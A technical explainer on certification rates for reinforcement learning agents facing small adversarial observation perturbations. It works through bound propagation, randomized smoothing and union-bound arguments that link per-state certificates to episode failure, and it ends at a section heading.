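# Per-state certification rates of reinforcement learning agents and what they say about episode failure

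## Agents, disturbed observations and certified actions

The certification rate of a reinforcement learning agent is the share of the states it visits, in undisturbed episodes, at which a mathematical proof shows that no small error in its observations could change its action. Researchers use the rate to measure how well a trained agent resists sensor noise and deliberate interference. It is simpler but harder to interpret than two alternatives, the reward an agent earns under attack and a proven lower bound on the reward of a whole episode. Recent work, such as *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026), concentrates on such bounds.

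### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent's environment is in some state. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game. The agent chooses actions using a policy π, where π(s) is the action it takes in state s. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward per episode.

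Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, is a standard test. The state is the picture on the screen, and the actions move a paddle. The agent wins a point when its opponent misses the ball and loses one when it misses, and final scores run from −21 to +21. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave their agents a greyscale crop of the screen, 84 by 84 pixels with brightness scaled between 0 and 1, and let them act on every fourth frame.

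*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a driving task called Highway, in which the state is a table of five rows and five columns. Each row gives the position and velocity of one vehicle, either the agent's own car or one of those closest to it. The agent can move a lane left, move a lane right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The reward is higher when the car keeps to the rightmost lane, drives fast and does not crash. An episode lasts at most 30 steps.

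Many of the agents in this literature choose through a value function, Q. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, E is the average over the states that might come next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates Q, and the agent simply takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose that on the highway the network gives 18 to doing nothing, 17.5 to slowing down and 6 to moving into an occupied lane. The agent does nothing. The difference between its best action and another one is the action gap, here 0.5 for slowing down and 12 for the lane change. An error that swaps the best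 action for slowing down costs little, if the estimates are right. The other swap could end in a collision.

### The observation adversary

An agent observes the state only through measurements such as camera images or sensor readings. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. The coordinates are slightly wrong, so the car follows a plan that would be right for its reported position and drives into a wall.

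Their model adds an adversary, ν, to the ordinary loop. When the environment is in state s, the adversary gives the agent only a disturbed version, ν(s), and the agent takes the action π(ν(s)). The reward and the next state still depend on the true state s and that action. In Pong, for example, the adversary can alter the picture of the ball to try to make the agent move the paddle the wrong way, but it cannot move the ball. The model therefore differs from work on changed physics, where a robot's limbs turn out heavier than they were in training, and from games in which an opponent's moves change the true state.

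The guarantee is useful even without a real attacker. The adversary represents the worst error of a given size, so a guarantee against it also covers errors within that size from a faulty lens or a drifting sensor.

The size limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and is usually 1/255 for Atari games. Screens store brightness in 256 levels, which are scaled to run from 0 to 1 in increments of 1/255, so this budget lets the adversary make every pixel one level lighter or darker, choosing again at every step. A person would see no difference. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked a standard DQN agent that had won all 50 of its undisturbed Pong games by 21 points, and it lost all 50 games under attack by the same margin. Agents that they trained specially for robustness kept their perfect score under the same attack.

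Interpreting a budget requires knowing its norm, the rule for measuring the size of an error. The 1/255 budget limits the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm). Wu and colleagues limit the square root of the summed squared changes (the ℓ2 norm). Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by one level gives an ℓ2 size of 84/255, or about 0.33. An adversary with that ℓ2 budget could instead change one pixel by 84 levels. Li and colleagues set one budget for the whole episode, which the adversary divides among the steps as it likes. A certification rate under one of these rules does not translate into a rate under another.

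### What a certificate promises at one state

A certificate for state s is a proof that π(ŝ) = π(s) for every observation ŝ within the budget of s, so no attack within that budget, known or unknown, can change the agent's action at that step. The proof comes from bounds on the network's outputs or from averaging over random noise.

A failed proof does not show that a harmful error exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, distinguish exact methods, which determine whether a harmful error exists, from conservative ones, which either certify or give no verdict, and may give no verdict even when no harmful error exists. Exact methods had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks, so most practical certificates are conservative. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports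 on an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Attacks changed the label of at least 33.4% of the test images, and another 20.5% were neither certified nor successfully attacked. An agent's uncertified state may likewise be one where an attack succeeds, or one where neither a proof nor a successful attack has been found.

A certificate also doesn't show that the action is a good one. Zhang and colleagues describe a toy environment with three states and two actions. An agent that always takes the first action there would be certified in every state, because no adversary can influence it by disturbing its observations. It collects the highest possible return, 100, if it starts in the second or third state, but if it starts in the first, it stays there forever and collects nothing.

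Trained agents show a milder form of this mismatch between certification and performance. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues on Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, an agent certified at every visited state scored 30.0, while another certified at 99.8% of its visited states scored 33.2. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which studies several agents that must find routes together, reports that the policies with the largest certified radius (the error size up to which the action provably stays the same) had low success when nothing disturbed them.

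Conversely, a changed action may be harmless. Oikarinen and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes raised an agent's score slightly. This did not surprise them, because their attack was designed only to make the agent choose a different action, which can turn out to be a better one.

### From single states to a rate

An evaluator measures the certification rate by letting the agent play undisturbed, attempting a proof at each state it visits, and dividing the number of successful proofs by the number of states. If a Highway episode runs for 30 steps and the proof succeeds at 27 of them, the rate is 0.9. Zhang and colleagues call this the action certification rate (ACR), and Wu and colleagues call it the certified ratio.

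Much of the appeal of per-state certification rates is practical, since the evaluator needs only ordinary episodes and one calculation per state. That calculation can take a few milliseconds for small networks, such as Murray's image classifiers. The noise-averaging method of Wu and colleagues takes two to nine seconds per state, but its total running time still grows only in proportion to the number of steps. By contrast, the time needed to search every sequence of actions an adversary could cause grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

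Another advantage of the certification rate over testing by attack is that it does not depend on the attacker's skill, so a stronger attack developed later cannot invalidate a certificate. Zhang and colleagues trained a standard agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and it scored about 3,168 undisturbed. Random noise within the budget lowered its average score to 2,915, but an attack they designed under the same budget lowered it to 779. Earlier, in image classification, defence after defence had seemed to work until someone wrote a stronger attack, as Cohen and colleagues recount.

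An agent's certification rate resembles certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that no error within the budget leads to a wrong label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes certified accuracy as the primary metric for classifiers trained with certification in mind. If 90% of the test images are certified and correctly labelled, no attack within the budget can push accuracy on the test set below 90%. An agent's rate of 0.9 does not similarly guarantee that at least 90% of its episodes will succeed under attack.

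### Where the comparison with image classification breaks

Unlike images, which come with correct labels, states do not come with correct actions. Murray distinguishes the certified rate, which counts inputs whose predicted label provably stays the same, from verified robust accuracy, which also requires that label to be right. The agent's certification rate corresponds to the certified rate, since the reference is the action the agent would have taken undisturbed, whether good or bad.

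A more serious difference is that a classifier's test images are fixed, whereas an agent's actions affect its later states. If an attack makes a classifier mistake a dog for a cat, the next image is unchanged. But suppose an adversary gets the highway agent to change lanes once, at an uncertified state in step 4. From step 5 the car has different neighbours at different distances, and the table it receives may resemble nothing in the undisturbed run. The evaluator attempted proofs along the clean trajectory, the sequence of states without disturbance, but none along the attacked trajectory the car is now on. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, one changed action early on can lead to a very different result, so a high certification rate need not bring a high reward.

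If every state of an episode is certified, the adversary cannot change any action, so the trajectories with and without disturbance are the same. This is the only case in which the certification rate is enough to tell whether the adversary can change the episode's outcome. Zhang and colleagues certified every state for one of their Pong agents, but they note that the guarantee covers only the starting conditions they tested. Certified accuracy has a similar limit, since it covers only the test images. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common name "certified defense" because the method gives no certificates on data it has not seen.

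Each agent generates its own states, so two agents' rates are also measured on different states. If one agent has a rate of 0.95 and another 0.90, the first may be more stable, or it may mostly visit states where stability is easy.

### Low scores and failed episodes

Evaluators usually report the average total reward over tens of episodes, while people who worry about safety tend to be concerned with specific bad events, such as a crash or a lost game. Here, an episode failure is an episode that ends in a named bad event of this kind, or with a score below a threshold stated in advance.

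The size of the drop in reward under attack does not determine whether an episode fails. A Pong agent whose score falls from +21 to +5 still wins the game despite losing 16 points, while a drop of only four points, from +2 to −2, turns a win into a loss. On the highway, an adversary that keeps the car slow lowers its reward throughout the episode without causing a collision. Averaging over games also hides individual results. A mean Pong score of zero over 50 games could come from 50 close games or from 25 crushing wins and 25 crushing defeats.

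Li and colleagues similarly object that most existing bounds on certified reward concern the expected total, whereas safety-critical uses call for aversion to risk. Their own bound therefore penalises returns that vary widely, but it still concerns the distribution of scores. Whether a car crashes depends on how the reward was built and which step the adversary disturbed.

An agent with a certification rate of 0.95 has no certificate at one in twenty of the states it visits. What this means for an episode depends on whether those states lie near hazards, where a wrong action does harm, or in places where almost any action will do. It also depends on how much the rate is affected by which states the agent visits when undisturbed, and on whether the rate predicts how badly an episode can go under attack, measured by score or by outright failure.

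## How a state is certified and how the rate is calculated

Published certification rates use two kinds of proof. Zhang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues use bound propagation, which tracks the range of possible observations through the neural network to calculate a limit on how far its outputs can change. Wu and colleagues use randomized smoothing. The agent averages its value estimates over many noisy copies of an observation, and a theorem gives a limit on how fast such an average can change.

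### Bound propagation

Let a* be the action that the agent takes in state s when nothing disturbs its observation. A deep Q-network keeps choosing a* as long as no other action's estimated value overtakes it, that is, as long as

Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ≤ 0

for every other action a and every observation ŝ within the budget. Trying the observations one by one is hopeless. If each of the 7,056 pixels in an 84-by-84 Pong image can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are more than 10^3366 possible images.

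Zhang and colleagues instead compute, for each other action, a number u that is provably at least as large as the left-hand side for all these observations at once. If u is zero or less for every other action, the state is certified. A highway agent with five actions needs four such numbers per state. A positive u is inconclusive, because u may be well above the largest value the left-hand side can reach.

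A toy network shows where u comes from. The agent has two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, and two actions, up and down. Its network has two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

Q(up) = 2h₁ and Q(down) = h₁ + h₂.

The function max(0, ·), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is called the ReLU and is standard in neural networks. In the state x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.2, the hidden units are h₁ = 0.8 and h₂ = 0.4, so Q(up) is 1.6, Q(down) is 1.2 and the agent goes up. The difference D = Q(down) − Q(up) = h₂ − h₁ is −0.4 in this state, and the agent would go down only if D rose above zero.

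Suppose an adversary can shift each reading by up to 0.05. Then x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and x₂ between 0.15 and 0.25. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, carries these ranges through the network one layer at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.70 and 0.90, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between 0.30 and 0.50. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLU does not change them. D is therefore at most 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20, and the state is certified.

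The same calculation fails at a budget of 0.15, where h₁ lies between 0.50 and 1.10 and h₂ between 0.10 and 0.70. The upper bound on D is then 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20. But no error of this size can change the action, because both hidden units stay positive and so D equals (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂, which is at most −0.10. The interval calculation overestimates the maximum of D because it combines the largest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.75, with the smallest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.45, and no single reading can have both values.

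Linear bounds avoid much of this error by carrying formulas in terms of the inputs through the network instead of bare ranges. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) describes how this works for ReLUs. If a unit's input is positive over the whole range, the unit is "active" and passes its formula on unchanged. If the input is always negative, the unit is "inactive" and outputs zero. If the range includes both signs, the unit is "undecided", and the method replaces it with two parallel lines, one above the ReLU's graph and one below. Linear bounds lose precision at undecided units. At a budget of 0.25, the toy network's h₂ becomes undecided, and the linear bound on D is 0.15, although the true maximum is 0.10.

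| Budget per reading | Interval bound on D | Linear bound on D | True maximum of D | Can the action change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.30 | No, and both methods prove it |
| 0.15 | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 | No, but only the linear bound proves it |
| 0.25 | +0.60 | +0.15 | +0.10 | Yes |

Everett and colleagues note that finding the exact range of a ReLU network's outputs is NP-complete, so the running time of every known exact method grows very quickly with network size. Evaluators therefore trade precision for speed. Interval bounds take about twice as much computation as running the network once, but Zhang and colleagues describe them as very loose. They use a mixed scheme that adds backward linear bounds and can take about three times the computation of a single run. The tightest relaxations can be orders of magnitude slower.

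The certified radius also depends on how the action values are compared at the end. In the test Oikarinen and colleagues describe, each action's value has its own range, and the action cannot change if the chosen action's range does not overlap any other. In the toy network, this test with interval bounds certifies the state only up to a budget of 0.05. Interval bounds on the difference D certify it up to 0.10, and the true limit is 0.20. One agent in one state thus has three certified radii, depending on the proof, so a certification rate describes an agent together with the method that certified it.

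Training can narrow the gap. Zhang et al. and Oikarinen et al. both include the bounds in the training loss, which pushes training towards networks on which those particular bounds are tight. A network trained in another way may be equally stable but receive few certificates.

The budget can differ between components of an observation. A robot may observe positions, angles and joint torques, which have different units and measurement errors, so Everett and colleagues give each component its own limit and set that limit to zero for any component the agent observes exactly. They also centre the set of possible states on the disturbed observation, because a working agent has no access to the true one. If the true state lies within the budget of the disturbed observation, a certificate there guarantees that the agent takes the same action it would have taken without the disturbance. An evaluator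 measuring a certification rate has the true states and centres the set on them instead.

### Randomized smoothing

Wu and colleagues replace the network's value estimate with an average:

Q̃(s, a) = the mean of Q(s + noise, a),

where the noise is an independent Gaussian draw for each component of the observation, with standard deviation σ. The smoothed agent takes the action with the highest average. A small shift in the observation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and since the old and new clouds largely overlap, the average can change only a little.

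To turn this into a certified radius, Wu and colleagues rescale the averages to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values the network can output, V_min and V_max. If q₁ is the rescaled average of the best action and q₂ that of the runner-up, the radius is

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.85) is about 1.04 because 85% of a standard normal distribution lies below that point. No error with an ℓ2 norm below r can change the smoothed agent's action.

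The proof uses the fact that, for any action, σ · Φ⁻¹(q) changes by at most d when the observation moves by a distance d. An adversary who moves the observation by d can therefore lower this value for the best action and raise it for the runner-up by at most d each. The runner-up can match the best action only if 2d is at least the original difference between their values, which means d must be at least r, half of that difference. The other actions start with lower values than the runner-up, so they need a larger d.

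Suppose a highway agent's values run from 0 to 20, the noise has σ = 0.5, and the two best actions have average values of 17 and 14. Dividing by 20 gives q₁ = 0.85 and q₂ = 0.70. Their inverse normal values are 1.036 and 0.524, so r = (0.5 / 2) × (1.036 − 0.524) = 0.128.

In practice nobody can compute the averages exactly. Wu and colleagues draw m = 10,000 noisy copies per state and allow for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the mean of m bounded samples is likely to stray from the true mean. Their allowance is

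Δ = (V_max − V_min) · √(ln(1/α) / 2m),

where α = 0.05 is the accepted chance of error. This comes to 1.2% of the range of values, or 0.245 in the example. They subtract Δ from the best action's average and add it to the runner-up's before computing the radius, which here falls from 0.128 to 0.106. If the two averages are less than 2Δ apart, they issue no certificate.

The formula also needs V_min and V_max, which nobody knows in advance for a value network. Wu and colleagues estimate them from sampled episodes and clip every network output to that range. Because clipping guarantees the range, a poor estimate can shrink the radius or distort the agent's values but cannot make the certificate false.

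More noise can increase or decrease the radius. The factor σ/2 grows, but heavier noise also narrows the gap between the actions' averages. If doubling σ to 1.0 brought the averages in the example to 16 and 15, the radius (before the allowance for sampling) would drop from 0.128 to 0.084. Wu and colleagues saw both outcomes on Freeway. The certified radius of an agent trained by Oikarinen and colleagues' method peaked at about 1.6 with σ = 1.0 and then declined, while the radius for agents trained by Zhang and colleagues' methods kept growing up to σ = 4.0. In Pong, where the agents tolerate much less noise, the suitable range for σ was 0.01 to 0.03.

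The certificate covers only the smoothed policy. If the original network has a narrow spike in its value for slowing down, an adversary can move the observation into the spike and change the original agent's action, while the smoothed agent's averaged value barely changes. An operator who wants the guarantee has to run the smoothed agent, which needs thousands of network evaluations per decision. Wu and colleagues report two to nine seconds per state with their set-up, which is too slow for driving a car.

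The running agent only approximates the smoothed policy, since it too estimates the averages from samples. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed image classifiers can abstain when the samples are inconclusive, but an agent must act at every step, so Wu and colleagues let it take the action with the highest sampled average whether or not the state is certified.

### From certificates to a rate

With bound propagation, the action certification rate of Zhang and colleagues for an episode of H steps is

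rate = (number of steps t with u(s_t, a) ≤ 0 for every a ≠ a*) / H.

The certification rate is reported over 50 episodes at a budget of 1/255. The definition doesn't specify how to combine episodes of different lengths. Suppose a highway agent completes one 30-step episode with every step certified, and crashes after ten steps in another, with four steps certified. Pooling all the steps gives 34/40 = 0.85, while averaging the two episodes' rates gives 0.70. Pooling gives less weight to short episodes, which on the highway are the ones that end in a crash.

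Wu and colleagues start from the certified radius r_t at each step and define a certified ratio for any radius r:

η_r = (1/H) · Σ 1{r_t ≥ r},

where 1{r_t ≥ r} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If five steps have radii of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.30, then η at 0.05 is 3/5 and η at 0.10 is 2/5. Plotting η against r gives a falling curve, and a rate at a single budget is one point on such a curve. For the Atari games they average over ten episodes of 500 steps each, so every episode has equal weight, but anything after step 500 goes unmeasured. They also plot the radius step by step, which in Pong rises and falls with the flight of the ball.

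An older measure, the average provable region, is the mean size of the region around each visited state in which the action provably stays the same. It uses more information than a rate at one budget, but large regions can offset small ones in the average. An agent with a radius of 2/255 at every step has the same average as one that alternates between 0 and 4/255, but at a budget of 1/255 their certification rates are 1 and 0.5, respectively.

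None of these definitions carries over directly to continuous actions, such as a steering angle or the torque on a robot's joint. Almost any change in the observation changes such an output slightly, so a proof that the action stays exactly the same is out of reach. Zhang and colleagues compute a bound on the movement instead:

U_s ≥ the largest value of ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ over all ŝ within the budget.

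On five simulated control tasks, their training made these bounds a few times smaller than those of standard agents. Calculating a rate from the bounds requires choosing a tolerance. If the bounds on a steering angle at five steps are 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 9 degrees, the rate is 0.4 with a tolerance of one degree and 0.8 with a tolerance of five. The tolerance should depend on how a deviation affects the car, which is hard to calculate. Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to bound how much reward is lost when an action changes by a bounded amount, except in the simplest environments, such as a balancing pendulum.

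### Why a certificate may be missing

An uncertified state may be dangerous, harmless or simply unresolved, and the certification rate counts all three alike.

In the dangerous case, an error within the budget makes the agent take a much worse action, as when the highway agent moves into an occupied lane.

In the harmless case, an error can change the action, but the alternative is about as good, like slowing down instead of doing nothing. Smoothing also gives a small certified radius, or none, when two actions are this close in value. If the highway agent's values for those two actions, 17.5 and 18, were the sampled averages in the earlier example, the gap of 0.5 would barely exceed the required 0.49, and the certified radius would be 0.0007.

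Oikarinen and colleagues accept overlap between the ranges of two actions with nearly equal values, so their loss multiplies each overlap by the difference in estimated value between the two actions. On the highway, the same overlap would count 24 times as much for the lane change, where the difference is 12, as for slowing down, where it is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' loss for Q-networks does not use this weighting because it is designed to keep the top action the same. Agents trained with Oikarinen and colleagues' method may therefore lack certificates at some states where a changed action would do little harm.

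The unresolved case is the toy network at a budget of 0.15 with interval bounds. No error within that budget changes the action, but the bound is too loose to prove it. Smoothing can fail similarly when the sampled averages are too close to tell apart with 10,000 draws.

Zhang and colleagues trained one set of agents against simulated attacks instead of bounds. These agents had a certification rate of zero in all four Atari games, yet the Pong agent still won every game by 21 points under attack. Either its bounds were loose or the attacks changed only actions that did not matter, and the rate would be zero in both cases.

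When a state fails certification, an evaluator can often still rule out some actions, because each alternative action has its own bound. If the highway agent's bounds rule out everything except doing nothing and slowing down, the state is uncertified but probably harmless. If they don't rule out the lane change, the evaluator can search for an attack that triggers it. A successful attack shows that the agent can be made to change lanes, while a tighter bound may rule that out.

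The label "harmless" depends on the agent's own value estimates, which can be wrong. Those estimates also assume that the agent acts well after the swap, so a small action gap limits the loss from one changed action but not the loss from an attack that continues for the rest of the episode.

### Confidence over many states

Bound propagation gives a deterministic proof, apart from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. If it certifies 500 states, all 500 certificates hold. Smoothing certificates are based on random samples, so with α = 0.05 each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

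This is tolerable for the certification rate alone. In an episode of 500 steps, the expected number of false certificates is at most 25, so they raise the rate by at most five percentage points on average. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, so the true increase is probably much smaller.

The chance of error matters far more for the claim that an adversary cannot change anything in the episode, because that claim requires every certificate to be correct. If the evaluator samples noise independently at each state, 95% confidence in each certificate guarantees a confidence of only 0.95^500, or about 7 in a trillion, that all 500 are correct. This is a lower bound, and the real probability may be far higher, but the 95% figure gives no useful assurance about the whole episode.

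Wu and colleagues give the same formula, (1 − α)^N, for their method of bounding the reward of a whole episode, where N is the largest number of possibly attacked states that the method explores. With only ten states, the confidence falls to 60%. They consider this confidence adequate because an attacker can usually disturb only a few steps, which is hard to reconcile with their own threat model, in which the adversary disturbs every step.

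To be 95% confident in all 500 certificates at once, an evaluator can allow each a 0.01% chance of error, since 500 such chances add up to 5%. Keeping the same allowance Δ then takes about 31,000 noisy copies per state instead of 10,000, which would raise the running time to roughly 6 to 28 seconds per state. The number of copies grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so covering all 5,000 states of ten such episodes would take about 38,000 copies per state.

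## Theory: what a certification rate implies about the worst episode

A short proof shows that an adversary cannot change anything in an episode if every step is certified. When even one certificate is missing, the certification rate still bounds the chance of failure, but for episodes of ordinary length that bound is useless unless the rate is extremely close to 1.

### When every visited state is certified

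Run the agent twice from the same starting state s₀, once undisturbed and once under attack. The environment may be partly random, as when other cars brake unpredictably, so fix its random draws in advance and use the same ones in both runs. The next state then depends only on the current state, the action and the draw w_t for that step:

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t).

Suppose every state on the clean trajectory is certified. Then the attacked trajectory is identical, which we can prove by induction. Both runs begin in s₀. If both are in state s_t at step t, the adversary shows the agent some observation within the budget of s_t. Because s_t is certified, the agent takes the same action as in the clean run, π(s_t). The same state, action and random draw produce the same reward and next state, so the runs also agree at step t + 1.

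The proof uses only the size of each error, so it holds however the adversary chooses its errors. It covers the adversary that Zhang and colleagues assume in their theory, whose error depends only on the current state and follows a fixed rule. It also covers the adaptive adversary that Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) consider in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which watches earlier observations and actions and can concentrate its errors on critical moments.

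The argument requires an agent without memory. A recurrent network carries an internal summary of past observations from one step to the next. A disturbed observation at step 3 might leave the action at step 3 unchanged but alter the summary, and so change the action at step 9. A certificate for such an agent would have to cover every summary that earlier disturbances could have produced.

Wu and colleagues express the same result through certified radii. In a deterministic environment, the return stays the same if the budget is below the smallest radius on the trajectory. For example, a five-step episode with radii of 0.30, 0.11, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.02 has a certified ratio of 4/5 at a budget of 0.05, but the whole episode is provably unchanged only for budgets below 0.02. If the adversary has one budget for the entire episode, as in the work of Kumar and colleagues, it can use the whole budget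 on a single step, so every radius still has to exceed the whole budget.

### From tested starts to new ones

The proof applies to only one starting state and one sequence of random draws, and no evaluator can test every combination. But a run of fully certified episodes, such as the 50 games that Zhang and colleagues certified for their best Pong agent, gives a statistical upper bound on how often new episodes contain an uncertified state.

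Let q be the share of episodes that are not fully certified. The chance of seeing 50 fully certified episodes in a row is (1 − q)^50, which falls to 5% when q is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. So after 50 such episodes, we can say with 95% confidence only that up to 5.8% of new episodes may not be fully certified. Lowering this limit to 1% requires 299 fully certified episodes in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% requires 2,995. The calculation assumes that the tested starts are independent samples from the starts the agent will later face, so it fails if the adversary can choose the start.

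An episode that is not fully certified can still go well. In Pong, the agent won all 50 undisturbed games by 21 points, so with the same confidence at least 94.2% of new games are both fully certified and won by that margin. Even if an adversary won all the remaining games by 21 points, the average score under attack would be 0.942 × 21 − 0.058 × 21, or about 18.6.

A printed rate of 1.000 does not show that every state in all 50 episodes was certified, because rates of 0.9995 and above round to the same figure. If the 50 episodes lasted 1,000 steps each, as many as 24 of the 50,000 states could be uncertified, each in a different episode, and the rate would still round to 1.000. Zhang and colleagues state that the guarantee covers all frames for Pong, but their table gives the rounded 1.000 for Freeway.

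### When some certificates are missing

The paired runs, which probability theorists call a coupling, are still useful when the certification rate is below 1. They coincide up to the first uncertified state on the clean trajectory and can separate only from there. Once they separate, later certificates on the clean trajectory no longer protect the attacked run. For example, if step 10 of 1,000 is uncertified and the runs separate there, the attacked run is unprotected even if the 990 steps after it are all certified in the clean run. Kumar and colleagues observe that a single failed step makes a reward guarantee built from per-step certificates either vacuous or impractical to compute, because computing it would require searching the tree of episodes that changed actions could lead to.

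An attacked episode can therefore fail only if the clean episode also fails or contains an uncertified state:

P(failure under attack) ≤ P(clean failure) + P(some clean state is uncertified).

An adversary can always leave the observations unchanged, so the worst-case failure probability is also at least P(clean failure). The last term is therefore the width of the interval that contains the worst-case failure probability.

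The certification rate comes in through this last term. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. With H steps per episode and a rate of p, the expected number of uncertified states is H(1 − p), so

P(failure under attack) ≤ P(clean failure) + H(1 − p).

If episodes differ in length, the same bound holds with H as the average length and p as the rate over all steps pooled. For smoothing certificates, the evaluator has to add the chance that one of them is false.

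Suppose the highway agent crashes in 2% of its undisturbed 30-step episodes and has a certification rate of 0.999. Under any attack within the budget, it crashes in at most 2% + 30 × 0.001 = 5% of episodes. At a rate of 0.9, the added term is 30 × 0.1 = 3, so the bound is useless because a probability never exceeds 1. Longer episodes require much higher rates for the bound to be useful.

| Steps per episode | Most an attack can add to the failure probability at a rate of 0.999 | Rate needed to keep this below 1% |
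|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 0.99967 |
| 200 | 20% | 0.99995 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.99999 |

These requirements would be strict even without the union bound. If each of 1,000 states were uncertified independently of the others, the exact requirement would be 0.9999899, which is practically the same.

To show with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99999, an evaluator would need about 300,000 certified states in a row, or 300 episodes of 1,000 steps, even if the states were independent. The evaluator could use the same 300 episodes to count how many are fully certified, which bounds P(some clean state is uncertified) directly, without multiplying by H. This count needs no further proofs, so evaluators could easily publish it next to the rate.

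### The same problem in imitation learning

Similar bounds appeared earlier in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions from demonstrations. The expert corresponds to the undisturbed agent, and the imperfect copy to the attacked agent. The share of the expert's states where the copy acts differently corresponds to the share of clean states where an attack changes the action, which is at most 1 − p.

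*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1 and the copy errs at a fraction ε of the expert's states, its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. One factor of T is the number of steps at which the first mistake can occur, and the other is the number of steps it can affect. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more general bound on the lost reward, of the order of RHε, where R is the range of possible total rewards. For certificates, the coupling gives a bound of R · H(1 − p), because an attack can reduce the total reward by at most R, and only in episodes with an uncertified clean state.

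Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the quadratic growth informally. If the copy errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers, its first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it loses the reward for the remaining H − t + 1 steps. For an episode of 1,000 steps with a reward of 1 per step, these terms sum to an expected loss of 368 at ε = 0.001 and 48 at ε = 0.0001. The bound H²ε gives 1,000 and 100.

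An agent can lose the full 100 points. Suppose one episode in ten begins at an uncertified fork where a wrong turn forfeits all 1,000 points, and every other state is certified. There is then one uncertified state per 10,000 steps, for a certification rate of 0.9999, and an adversary lowers the agent's average reward by 100 points. If the uncertified state came at the last step instead, the rate would be the same, but the average loss would be 0.1 points, a thousandth as much.

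The damage is also smaller when the agent can recover. Ross and colleagues prove that if one wrong action adds at most u to the total loss when the expert acts from then on, the total loss rises by at most uTε. Foster and colleagues call the corresponding quantity the recoverability parameter. On the highway, braking once needlessly does little harm, so u would be small if braking were the only possible mistake. But this tighter bound requires ε to be the error rate on the states that the copy itself visits. Its counterpart for an attacked agent weights each loss of value by how often the attacked agent visits the state, and a certification rate includes no measurements from the states visited under attack.

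Foster and colleagues also avoided the dependence on H by analysing how copies trained with a particular loss function behave over whole trajectories instead of single steps. The counterpart for certificates is the share of episodes that are not fully certified. The average loss of reward is at most this share multiplied by R, however long the episodes are.

### What the average leaves open

A certification rate does not determine the share of episodes open to attack. Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 0.984 for their most robust agent in BankHeist, an Atari game. If each episode lasted 200 steps, an average episode would have 200 × 0.016 = 3.2 uncertified states, and 1,000 episodes would have 3,200 in total. The number of episodes open to attack depends on how these 3,200 states are spread across episodes.

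| Where the 3,200 uncertified states fall | Fully certified episodes | Most episodes an adversary could change |
|---|---|---|
| Three or four in every episode | 0 of 1,000 | 100% |
| Independently at each step | about 40 of 1,000 | 96% |
| All in the same 16 episodes | 984 of 1,000 | 1.6% |

In general, the share of fully certified episodes is at most p and at least 1 − H(1 − p). The upper limit holds because an episode has at most H uncertified states, so the uncertified states must be spread over at least a share 1 − p of the episodes. The lower limit is above zero only when p exceeds 1 − 1/H, which is 0.995 for 200 steps. For RoadRunner, another Atari game, the agent's rate was 0.475, so if the episodes were equally long, at most 47.5% of them could have been fully certified, and possibly none were.

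Either end of this range can occur in practice. In Pong, the certified radius dips with each flight of the ball. If those dips fall below the budget, every game contains uncertified states, as in the first row of the table. An agent that is stable except after a few unusual starts is closer to the last row. Its operator could perhaps recognise those starts and refuse to run the agent from them.

### Two extreme agents

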